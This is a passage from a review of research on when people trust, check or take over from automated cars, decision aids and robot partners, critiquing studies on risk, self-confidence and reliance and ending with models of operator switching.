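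Whether watching the robot is worthwhile doesn't depend on how well the operator drives, provided that a stopped robot does no damage. Suppose watching takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm and lets the operator stop the robot before half of its failures. With a harm of 20, watching prevents an expected 0.08 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.8 units of harm, which isn't worth the effort. With a harm of 100, it prevents 4 units, which is. Higher stakes therefore give every operator who can spot the robot's mistakes a reason to watch it more closely, but give only some operators a reason to take the joystick.

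### Drivers in a swerving car

The fullest recent evidence comes from automated driving. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulator of a car with conditional automation. Such a car drives itself for stretches while the driver does something else, but the driver must take over when needed. The participants had held a licence for nearly 14 years on average and had little or no experience of automated driving.

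Participants took several drives of about 15 minutes each along the same 33 km of motorway, and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove itself. In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the automation worked reliably. In the high-risk drive, heavy rain cut visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told participants that half of their promised pay depended on how well the drive went. The researchers paid everyone in full afterwards.

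A voice over the intercom asked drivers eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. The simulator counted how often they switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Effect size in the paper | Effect size implied by the *t* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average trust** | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
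| **Takeovers per drive** | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| **Share of looking time spent on the tablet** | 42% | 27% | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The effect sizes are supposed to be the average change divided by how much that change varied between drivers. The last column shows the figures calculated that way from the paper's *t* values. The effects are large whether we use these figures or the paper's. The tests cover all 40 drivers for trust, but only 34 for takeovers and 33 for looking.

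Trust, takeovers and watching all changed as one would expect if danger makes people rely less. But the experiment can't show which part of the "high risk" caused the changes. Rain makes driving harder for both the car and the driver, the pay rule raises the cost of failure, and swerving is clear evidence that the car's driving is getting worse. A driver who took over at each of the four swerves would have produced more takeovers than the average, even without considering the rain or the money.

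The third drive suggests that swerving alone could account for much of the drop in trust. Ebinger and colleagues left out the extra risk and made the car swerve strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half of the drivers met these failures early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, not a significant difference. Average trust in the high-risk drive had been 34% lower than in the low-risk drive. The similarity between these figures is partly coincidence, because the strong swerves were much worse than the slight ones and drivers gave the later ratings just after a failure. But bad steering can lower trust by this much in a drive with no rain and no threat to anyone's pay.

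Another weakness is that everyone did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this can only have worked against their hypotheses, because people tend to trust and use automation more as they get used to it. Their argument accounts for familiarity but not for other effects of order, such as drivers growing bored with the videos and looking up more. The researchers also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, so a driver who trusted the car less in the rain may have concluded that the second version was worse.

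The paper doesn't mention asking participants how risky each drive felt. Its claim that the bad weather created a sense of risk is based on an earlier simulator study that used the same kind of weather.

### Separating fog from a faulty warning

*The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) separates some of the factors that Ebinger and colleagues combined. In its experiment, a simulated car kept its lane and speed. It announced stopped vehicles ahead and told the driver either that no action was needed or to take control. Meanwhile, drivers searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for each Q they found and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop.

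The researchers varied what they call internal risk by making the warnings either right every time or wrong for 30% of the stopped vehicles. They varied external risk with fog, which reduced how far ahead drivers could see a stopped vehicle from about 14 seconds to about 7. Each driver did all four combinations, in an order balanced across participants, and rated perceived risk and trust after each.

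In early results from 27 drivers, unreliable warnings lowered trust and fog made little difference. *How Internal and External Risks Affect the Relationships* reports an experiment of the same design with 37 drivers, in which reliability also raised trust and visibility had no significant effect.

This makes it more likely that the car's swerving, rather than the rain, lowered trust in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues. It also fits the worked choice, because fog is bad for the driver too and so doesn't obviously widen the gap between the driver and the car. The fog was fairly mild, though, and heavier weather might have had more effect.

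Drivers who trusted the car more watched the road less, but this link was weaker in fog, a difference that trust ratings alone would not have shown. Fog may have given even trusting drivers a reason to watch the road.

### A human adviser against a map

Danger can affect reliance differently when people can choose between a machine and another person. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose a route for a military convoy. A human aid recommended a route, and an automated map provided separate information. They set the risk to low, moderate or high by changing how exposed the routes were to attack.

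People followed the human less in the high-risk scenario, which Lyons and Stokes take to suggest that they relied more on the map. However, people's stated intentions to rely on each did not differ, so their behaviour did not match their intentions, as in Lee and See's model.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) found something close to the opposite with the same task. Each of the 126 students made one choice. The map showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active, which implied a safest route, while an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who perceived one standard deviation more risk rated their trust in the officer about 0.23 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. Perceived risk had no significant relationship with trust in the map.

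These results conflict less than they seem to. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and recorded what people chose. Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same danger and compared students who found it more or less frightening. The researchers also asked about trust and risk after the choice, when a student who had followed the officer had a motive to speak well of him. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, an earlier paper by Pearson, Welk and colleagues on the same students, reported that perceived risk predicted trust but not which route the students picked.

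The high-risk scenario may also have changed more than the stakes. Because the map's evidence consists of past attacks, making the routes more dangerous can make the map's evidence against the officer's route more striking, and people would be right to give it more weight. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human's recommendations in the original experiment were consistent across scenarios. In their own version, the students could choose a third route that neither source recommended. If Lyons and Stokes also offered one, people who rejected the human's recommendation didn't necessarily follow the map's.

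The map is also very different from a robot teammate. Pearson and colleagues concede that it was "not true automation", because it took over no part of the task. The convoy results concern which source of information people prefer, and provide little evidence about whether they would let a machine drive the convoy.

A small study suggests that people prefer human teammates when something important depends on the result. In *ESCAPE with PARTNER* (Marble, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020), 28 video-game players solved virtual escape rooms with a human or a software partner. Half of the players asked for the human before the first room, and about 68% did before the third. The researchers then told the players that they were in first place and asked which partner they would want for a tiebreaker, and about 90% chose the human. But the preference was already growing before the tiebreaker was mentioned,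 and the tiebreaker was hypothetical. Players were also poor at telling which partner they had played with, so their choice can't have depended much on how the two had actually performed. The researchers call their results preliminary.

### More checking with no less trust

Ebinger and colleagues cite a clearer mismatch between trust and behaviour, from a virtual-reality experiment by Hoesterey and Onnasch. Sixty-five people had to walk out along a ramp to repair a machine, sometimes half a metre above the ground and sometimes 70 metres. First they had to work out which atmospheric condition threatened the ramp and protect it with the right coating. If they chose wrongly, the ramp cracked and they could fall in the simulation.

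An automatic aid helped with the diagnosis. For one group, it named the exact condition and the coating to use. For the other, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they still had to check the instrument readings. The aid was always right, but participants didn't know that.

People in Hoesterey and Onnasch's study said the walk felt riskier at 70 metres than near the ground, but they trusted the aid equally at both heights. However, those who received the full diagnosis checked more of the readings before stepping out at 70 metres, and took about 43 seconds per trial compared with 39 near the ground. The other group, who had to read the instruments anyway, checked about equally at both heights.

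It is reasonable to trust an aid just as much but check it more. The aid was exactly as good at 70 metres as at half a metre, so people had no reason to expect less of it. A mistake at 70 metres would have been more serious, though, so checking was more worthwhile. In the swerving car, by contrast, the machine got worse as the danger rose, and both trust and reliance fell.

The experiment also shows that the effect of risk on checking depends on the kind of automation. When an aid leaves part of the diagnosis to the person, she has to check whatever the risk. Risk can only increase checking when the machine's advice is complete enough for people to act on without checking. The search robot's operator has to look at the image if it reports "heat source in the north corner", however safe the building is, but when it reports "room empty" she can move on, and whether she looks may depend on the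 stakes.

Stakes may also affect how strongly trust affects behaviour. In the dissertation *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) gave 88 people a flight simulation with a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. Half the participants, the high-risk group, faced a longer session without extra pay if they did badly.

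Chancey distinguished between acting on an alarm and carrying on calmly when there is none. More false alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm, and more misses made them less willing to carry on without one. In the high-risk groups, false alarms changed behaviour by lowering people's trust. Trust did not explain the effect of false alarms in the other groups, and it did not explain the effect of misses at all.

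Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust mediates the effect of a machine's errors on people's reliance only when people face an obvious choice about depending on the machine and have something to lose. Mayer and colleagues likewise claim that trust matters only where there is risk. So if trust hardly predicts reliance in an experiment with nothing at stake, participants may not have cared enough about the outcome to act on their opinion of the machine.

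The driving results suggest the opposite, since trust was a weaker predictor of how much drivers watched the road in fog. But fog is a very different threat from a longer session. Drivers who can barely see have a reason to watch the road however much they trust the car. The threat of staying late doesn't give people a similar reason to ignore their opinion of an alarm.

### Money at stake with an autonomous teammate

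The experiment that most cleanly changed only the stakes was part of a project for the US Air Force. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the project's final report, describes how 30 participants each used four simulated drones to defend a no-fly zone alongside an autonomous teammate that controlled four more. The participant and the teammate each had an area to protect, but participants could send their drones into the teammate's area and do its job.

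Everyone started with $50. The low-risk group stood to lose $10 if they scored below a set standard, and the high-risk group stood to lose $40. Shaw picked $40 because earlier research had found that losses start to weigh especially heavily on people at about that amount. The report mentions no check on how risky the task felt. Still, people were randomly assigned to the groups, and the teammate and the enemies did not differ between them.

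People with $40 at stake intervened more in the teammate's area. Fewer enemies got through in their group, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high, and give themselves unnecessary work.

People could stop more enemies without scoring more because an enemy in the teammate's area was worth more points if the teammate destroyed it. For a major enemy there, the participant earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed it, earned 30 if the participant did, and lost 30 if it reached the no-fly zone. If the teammate stops such an enemy with probability *p*, leaving it to the teammate earns 50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) points on average, which is less than 30 only when *p* is below 0.75. So even a participant who never missed should have stepped in only if the teammate would miss more than a quarter of the time. The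 points for minor enemies were half as large, so the threshold was the same.

That threshold is the same whether $10 or $40 depends on the score. In the worked choice, the downside of taking over stayed fixed while the harm grew. Here, people lost points by intervening, and points decided whether they kept their money, so a larger sum made the consequences of both intervening and failing more serious. A participant who only wanted to keep the money should have played the same way in both groups. The extra interventions look more like nervousness, or greater effort overall, than better judgement of when to help.

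Shaw's conclusion that participants relied too little on the teammate is still not certain. More enemies got through the teammate's area than through the participants' own, so some of their help may have been useful. With only 30 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference in scores.

Shaw treats interventions as a measure of low trust, but people with more to lose may step in more often without trusting the teammate less. In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation from the same university, Satterfield also compared trust in an autonomous teammate at low and high risk, and found mixed results on whether higher risk lowers trust. People trusted automation less if they had seen it fail during training.

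### How real the harm was, and how busy people were

None of these participants could get hurt. The worst outcome was a virtual fall lasting a second and a half, and most participants faced only a smaller payment or a worse score. People may respond less to simulated danger than to real danger, so these experiments could understate the effect of real danger. They could also overstate it, because fear wears off. In Hoesterey and Onnasch's experiment, the high ramp felt less risky by the end of a single session. A firefighter who has sent robots up a hundred unsafe staircases may feel very little fear at the next one, although it is no safer. Studies on public roads, such as the one in which Stapel and colleagues had people use driving support in traffic, involve real danger, but researchers can't ethically make a road more dangerous to see what drivers do.

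Workload also matters, because people need spare attention to respond to danger. In the convoy task, students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that these students had too little capacity left to judge whether to trust it. They also cite earlier research in which people with a higher workload relied more on automation. Both findings can be true, since busy people may leave a machine running even if they don't trust it. In the worked choice, taking over is a greater burden for a busy operator. If that burden rises from 1 to 4, she should leave the robot in charge even at a harm of 100, where she would otherwise have taken the joystick. Experiments that give people a demanding second task, such as the letter search in the driving experiments, may therefore find a weaker effect of risk than experiments without one.

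### Stakes and self-confidence together

Higher stakes may push confident people to take over and unconfident people to keep relying on the machine. Researchers could test this by measuring both risk and self-confidence in one experiment. Ebinger and colleagues, Shaw, and Pearson and colleagues all varied or measured risk, but none reports asking people how well they thought they would do the job without the machine.

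The nearest thing is *Leading the Convoy*, which compared the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces on the convoy task. The soldiers were 38 years old on average, twice the students' age. They perceived less risk than the students, with an average rating of 3.14 against 4.52, and reported a lower workload. They were also significantly more likely to reject both the map and the officer and pick the remaining route. (The students' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.79, which is impossible with that average on the five-point scale that Pearson and colleagues describe, so the question probably had more points.)

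The soldiers perceived less risk than the students but did not rely more on their advisers, as we would expect if perceived risk simply made people rely less. The obvious explanation is expertise, since people who have planned real convoys may see less danger in a simulated one and also trust their own reading of the map more. But the soldiers also differed from the students in age, training and many other ways, and the study did not measure self-confidence, so it can't separate the effect of self-confidence from the effects of those other differences.

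The gap matters most for robots that people operate from a distance. The drivers in the swerving car had years of driving practice, and most probably thought they could steer better than a car that kept drifting towards the next lane. For people like that, the worked example predicts more takeovers as the stakes rise, which is what happened. The search robot's operator may have had only a few hours of practice, so higher stakes could instead make her leave the robot in charge.

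## What do experiments with robot partners show?

People who are sure of an answer are more likely to keep it when a robot disagrees. It is unclear whether higher stakes make people rely less on a robot, just as it was for automated cars and convoy advisers. In most of these experiments, though, people worked with a simulated robot on a screen or in a headset rather than a physical one.

In some experiments with physical robots, a hidden person controls the robot while participants believe it is autonomous. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, is a fair way to study how people treat a robot, but the robot may behave more sensibly than an autonomous one would.

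### Decisions to kill on a robot's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose targets for an imaginary military drone. The researchers preregistered both, recording their predictions and plans in advance.

The drone visited 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilians. At each one, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they either fired a missile or withdrew. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

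The robot ran on a program, without a hidden operator, and could not interpret the photographs. It disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of whether they were right. It had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 students | 423 people online |
| **First answers that were right** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
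| **Answers reversed when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| **Initial confidence in answers people kept despite disagreement** | 66 | 67 |
| **Initial confidence in answers people reversed** | 49 | 50 |

People were about as ready to change their minds when deciding whether to kill. After the robot disagreed with their first identification, their decision on whether to fire the missile went against that identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

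The drop in accuracy applies only to trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Their accuracy over all 12 trials therefore probably fell about half as much, by roughly 9 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. They would still have been more accurate if they had ignored the robot.

Participants would have had difficulty noticing that the random robot's advice was worthless. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time on about four trials in 12, if their errors were unrelated. The random robot disagreed on six, and two extra disagreements are weak evidence that a robot is useless. Someone who thinks she is guessing has even less evidence, because she should expect to disagree half the time with any adviser, including a perfect one. Low self-confidence can therefore stop a person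 from detecting a useless robot.

The 17-point difference in confidence between the answers people kept and those they reversed is large, and it was almost the same in both experiments. But Holbrook and colleagues measured confidence and did not change it, so the difference doesn't show that confidence made people resist the robot. A participant who clearly remembered the symbol had a good reason both to feel sure and to keep her answer. The difference may also exist partly because some people are generally surer and more stubborn than others. A better test would be to lead randomly chosen participants to believe they had done well during practice.

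Holbrook and colleagues report that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones. This fits the idea that a clear memory helped people keep their right answers, but the averages from the second experiment are hard to reconcile with it. If people had reversed 67.3% of their answers regardless of which were right, about 45% of their final answers would have been right. Reversing right answers less often should have raised that figure, but the actual figure was 41.3%. The averages would fit only if people's first answers had been much more accurate than usual on the trials where the robot disagreed. The first experiment does not have this problem, because reversing right and wrong answers equally often would have left 46% right and the actual figure was 53.8%.

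The second experiment also came close to testing the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis. Participants rated their own and the robot's ability to identify the targets from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), giving the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. The more capable they considered the robot relative to themselves, the more often they reversed their answers when it disagreed. This supports the loose version of the hypothesis. However, participants gave the ratings after the task, so those who had often deferred to the robot may have chosen ratings that justified doing so.

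The robot's random opinions also changed people's confidence in their answers. Their confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, although random agreement was no evidence that they were right. It fell by 8 or 9 points when the robot disagreed and they kept their answer anyway. An operator whose robot often happens to agree with her may therefore come to overrate her own judgement.

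Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the decisions feel serious by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. But everyone heard the same story, so the experiments can't show whether people would have relied on the robot more or less if they had risked only a wrong answer in a quiz.

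### Does it matter whether the robot is physically there?

In the first experiment, 66 of the students sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid robot that turned its head, gestured and changed its expression. The other 69 saw the same robot projected at the same height. Students who shared a room with the robot rated it slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.86. However, Holbrook and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the robot influenced their identifications, decisions to kill or confidence.

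The robot's appearance also mattered little in the second experiment, where all the robots were on a screen. When their partner disagreed, people reversed 67.9% of their answers if it was a talking humanoid, 68.9% if it was a talking machine with cameras, and 65.1% if the machine showed its opinions as text.

Earlier research sometimes found larger effects of a robot's physical presence. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people were more likely to follow a strange suggestion, such as throwing books in the bin, when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that their own robot was so humanlike in both versions that its physical presence added little.

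A simpler explanation may be that the robot's task, commenting on pictures, didn't require a body. Physical presence should matter more with a robot arm that swings near someone's hands, because the arm could injure them and a projection can't. A comparison of 66 people with 69 could also easily miss a modest difference. The result gives some reason to apply findings about screen advisers to robots that only give advice, but it has little bearing on robots that move things or people.

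### When the robot reports how well it expects to do

Holbrook's participants could reject the robot's advice but could not take control from it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people a choice much more like the search operator's, although their robot was simulated and moved around a simple grid.

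In one experiment, 155 people recruited online had to get a robot to a goal past obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could switch at any time between steering it with buttons and letting it drive itself. Falling into a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot off course, but only while it was driving itself.

Before some of the tasks, the robot reported how well it expected to do, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the report was based on 100 simulated attempts at the same map. For others, the researchers picked it at random. They then compared the number of moves the robot made on its own with the number the participant made:

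*control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / all moves*

The control proportion runs from −1, when the person does all the driving, to +1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 24 of 30 moves, the control proportion is (24 − 6) / 30 = 0.6.

People did more of the driving themselves when the robot's report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Robots fell into craters less often when they gave reports based on simulations than when they gave no report. But people also abandoned more tasks when the robot gave a report, so some failures were probably avoided because nobody finished the task.

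The accurate reports did not significantly raise people's trust in the robot, even though they affected who drove. Conlon and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire measured trust in the robot's driving but not in its reports. It may also have missed an effect because participants completed it only after a group of tasks. Someone who let the robot drive on easy maps and took over on hard ones could have had the same average trust as someone who treated every map alike. In Lee and See's terms, the reports may have made that person's trust more specific without raising it.

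The pay rules encouraged automatic driving. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they gave up, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Someone who steered the robot across 30 squares lost 3 points, as many as for giving up. Even a person who was certain to reach the goal by hand would keep only 2 points, so she would do better on average by letting the robot drive all the way, unless its chance of failing was above 60%. Participants still used automatic mode after bad reports, and Conlon and colleagues wondered whether this showed a bias towards automation, but participants may just have been protecting their bonus.

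This kind of report covers only the robot's side of the comparison, and Conlon and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they could steer.

In *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wolff (2022) found that displaying a robot's confidence had no clear effect on how much people relied on it. The 66 participants directed a robot through a collapsed building in the video game Roblox. They believed the robot was autonomous, but an experimenter was controlling it. For each victim, the robot recommended a response, such as a first-aid kit or a medical evacuation, and participants made the final choice. They followed about 70% of the recommendations whether or not the robot displayed its confidence. The displays did not significantly increase trust either.

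The robot's confidence averaged 70%, which matched its accuracy, but Wolff randomised the figure for each victim. The displays could therefore hardly have helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, much like the less useful adviser in the robot-driving experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

People followed 70% of the robot's recommendations, and the robot was right 70% of the time. Wolff concludes that they relied on it about the right amount, but the match doesn't show that they followed the right recommendations. If the robot is right about 14 of 20 victims, an operator who follows only those 14 recommendations has done perfectly, but one who follows eight of the right ones and all six wrong ones has also followed 14. Wolff had told participants that the robot was about 70% accurate, and acknowledges that this could explain the match better than the confidence displays do.

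### Raising the cost of a robot's mistakes

*The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (Talone, 2019) reports a virtual-reality experiment at the University of Central Florida. Participants watched the perimeter of a search area while a simulated robot teammate looked for target objects inside. The robot's reliability was 90% in some surroundings and 10% in others. Some participants received full information about its reliability and what affected it, while others received very little. If the robot missed an object, the consequences were more serious for some participants than for others.

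People with full information relied on the robot more when it was doing well and less when it was doing badly. The seriousness of its mistakes did not affect how appropriately people relied on it.

Higher stakes could still have changed how much participants relied on the robot overall. If higher stakes made them doubt the robot everywhere, they would have relied on it less both where it was poor and where it was good. The first change would improve appropriate reliance and the second would worsen it, so a measure of appropriate reliance could show no difference.

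The robot's two levels of reliability were also so far apart that the stakes should rarely have changed the best choice. Suppose a participant would miss 20% of the objects herself. If the robot misses 10%, she should rely on it whatever is at stake. If it misses 90%, she should step in whenever a miss is at least about 1.4 times as bad as the effort of stepping in. Researchers would be more likely to detect an effect of risk if the person and the robot were about equally good at searching.

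In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) kept a simulated hospital robot's success rate at 75% while varying the difficulty of its deliveries, which went to either one room or several. In each of 60 trials, online participants chose whether to let the robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. They were slightly less likely to let it work on its own when the delivery went to several rooms.

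The researchers analysed data from 16 people. They used a statistical model to estimate whether a person's trust was high or low at each moment, and how likely the person was to send the robot at each level of trust.

| | One room | Several rooms |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | 100% | 91% |
| **Low trust** | 51% | 46% |

Mangalindan and colleagues attribute the lower figures for several rooms to perceived risk, which they say increases with complexity, but they did not measure perceived risk. They asked participants after each trial how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10, and the paper describes no question about how likely or harmful a failure seemed. Participants may instead have thought the robot was worse at long rounds, or that they themselves were better at them. The differences of 9 and 5 percentage points are also small for such a small sample, and the paper gives no margin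 of error for them.

The scoring also makes these choices harder to interpret, because steering was the better option in every trial. Participants gained 50 points if the robot delivered the medicine on its own, lost 100 if it failed, and gained 30 for steering it. At a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. Judged by points, people sent the robot too often, and their caution about complex deliveries brought them closer to the best choice. They may have been willing to give up points to avoid the effort of steering. But steering to several rooms presumably took more effort, which should have made them send the robot more often on complex deliveries, yet they sent it less often.

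People can also reject a robot's advice because they give a particular harm more weight than the robot does. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a total of 54 people searched a simulated town for gunmen. A drone estimated the danger at each site, and participants received a recommendation on whether to use an armoured robot for protection. Deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, but anyone who met a gunman without it lost 5 health points.

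If the chance of a gunman is 20%, going in unprotected reduces health by one point on average. Two people can agree on that estimate and still disagree about whether one health point is worth 15 seconds. When the system started with no good estimate of participants' priorities, participants trusted it more and agreed with it more often if it learned and adopted their priorities than if it kept its own. The team's measured performance was about the same either way. A person can therefore accept the robot's estimate of the danger and still override it because their priorities differ.

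### Following a robot out of a building

The best-known experiment with a physical robot took place at Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues first had a robot guide people when there was no emergency. According to R&D World, participants thought they were only following it to a conference room to complete a survey and read an article, and a hidden researcher was controlling it. The robot guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed the robot.

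The researchers also ran smaller tests in which the robot failed in other ways. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave safely by the way they had come in. According to R&D World, 37 people across all the tests followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) adds that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself.

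These people could not take control of the robot, only decide whether to follow its directions, and for that they needed confidence in their own knowledge of the building. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so its results can't show whether confidence, trust or perceived risk affected their decisions.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that people were much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in a simulation. Participants recruited online had to escape a virtual maze twice, and each time they could choose a simulated robot as a guide. To create time pressure, the researchers either offered a bonus for leaving quickly or set a time limit for surviving. Some of the robots took a long detour or stopped where there was no exit.

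After poor guidance, reported trust fell by 53%. Reported trust also correlated strongly (0.745) with the choice to use the robot. Part of that correlation may come from the wording of the trust question. After each round, participants said whether they had trusted the robot when they made their decision, and those who had just used it could hardly say no without seeming inconsistent.

The researchers suggested that the robot in the building became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency, according to GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute. The two experiments also presented the choice differently. In the maze, people were asked directly whether they wanted the robot, just after they had seen it fail at the same job. In the building, people met a robot that was already giving directions, and its earlier mistakes had happened when nothing was urgent.

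Another possibility is that the people in the building didn't believe there was a fire. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* says that participants in a trust study must believe they are at risk and care about what they could lose. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that a convincing emergency is hard to stage because people know they are in an experiment. A more frightening staged emergency could make them panic and get hurt.

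If participants took the alarm to be part of the study, following the robot was sensible, because it was probably what the researchers seemed to want and they risked nothing by doing so. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, they would not have needed to trust it. The maze players also knew that they were safe, and they still lost trust in a bad guide, so a lack of real danger doesn't always make people compliant. But the maze players had a bonus or a time limit to worry about, while people in the building who thought the alarm was staged had neither.

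Researchers can use virtual reality to make danger vivid without physically staging an emergency. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and Wagner used it to simulate an active shooter, and participants took the crisis seriously. This partly answers the objection, although people can take a simulation seriously while knowing they are safe.

Other people may influence evacuees as much as the robot does. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) cites earlier simulation experiments in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. If the crowd has that much influence, the fact that all 26 people in one building obeyed a robot would be a poor guide to what people do when a robot directs a full corridor one way and most of the crowd goes the other.

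### Sending a robot instead of a person

Danger can also be a reason to use a robot, because then no human has to face it. In *The Relationship Between Trust and Use Choice in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Sanders and colleagues had people rate their trust in a robot and then choose between the robot and a human for a task. People who trusted the robot more were more likely to choose it, but the task also had a large influence. Participants more often picked the robot for a job in which someone was likely to die, and said safety was their main concern. For routine warehouse work they picked the human, mostly because they didn't want a worker to lose their job and income.

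The result from Sanders and colleagues seems to conflict with the evidence that people rely less on machines when they perceive more risk, but their study asked who should be exposed to the danger. In the driving experiments, drivers were in the car whether or not they were steering, so taking over did not expose anyone else to danger.

The search robot's operator faces both kinds of choice. A cracked staircase is a good reason to send the robot up instead of a firefighter, even if she doubts that it will reach the top. Once the robot is on the stairs, the same crack may be a reason for her to take over the controls, if she thinks she can drive better. A researcher who asked only how dangerous the staircase was could find that perceived risk either increased or reduced people's reliance on the robot, depending on which choice came next.

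### Which of the influences did these studies measure?

The experiments that describe their ratings in most detail leave gaps in different places.

| Study | Robot | Trust | Confidence in oneself | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holbrook and colleagues** | Physical or projected in the first experiment, on a screen in the second | Inferred from reversals and ratings of the robot's intelligence | Decision confidence, plus own capability in the second experiment | Not rated |
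| **Conlon and colleagues** | Simulated | Questionnaire | Not rated | Not rated |
| **Wolff** | Simulated, secretly run by a person | Questionnaire | Not rated | Not rated |
| **Mangalindan and colleagues** | Simulated | Rating after every trial | Not rated | Not rated |

Talone changed the consequences of the robot's mistakes, and the evacuation researchers staged a danger, but these manipulations do not measure how much risk participants felt. None of these studies bases its main findings on ratings of trust, self-confidence and perceived risk from the same people.

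## Can a model predict when a person will take over?

Existing models predict people's choices between manual and automatic control better than guessing, but they can't reliably predict when an operator is about to take over from a robot. The most developed models combine trust with either self-confidence or perceived risk, and none combines all three.

A robot that could predict an override could act before it happened. If the search robot's operator is about to stop it at the foot of a safe staircase, it could show her its planned route. If she has good reason to step in, it could slow down and hand over control while still on level ground. It could also ask for help first. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) models a supervisor's trust and how engaged they are in a second task, and uses both to work out when the robot should ask. The model in *When To Seek Help* (2024)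 gives one probability of reliance for high trust and another for low trust, and interpolates between them. For example, if the operator relies on the robot 90% of the time when her trust is high and 40% when it is low, and the two are equally likely, the model predicts that she will rely on it 65% of the time.

Predicting that someone won't take over can matter just as much. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, imagine two drivers of an automated car who rate their trust in it from 0 to 1. The first driver's trust is 0.9 and would have to fall below 0.3 before it stopped being a reason to use the automation. The second driver's trust is 0.5, with a threshold of 0.4. If the car will soon need a human driver, the first driver should get an earlier warning, because people who trust a car too much tend to take over badly.

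### Why people switch late

In the model that Gao and Lee built for the orange-juice plant, the operator has one belief about how capable the automatic controller is and another about how capable she is. Her trust and self-confidence follow these beliefs gradually. Her preference for the machine is her trust minus her self-confidence, and without random noise it changes like this:

*preference now = (1 − s) × previous preference + s × (machine's believed capability − her own believed capability)*

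The number *s* determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and Gao and Lee set it at 0.5. The switching threshold is 0.27, so she takes over below −0.27 and hands control back above +0.27.

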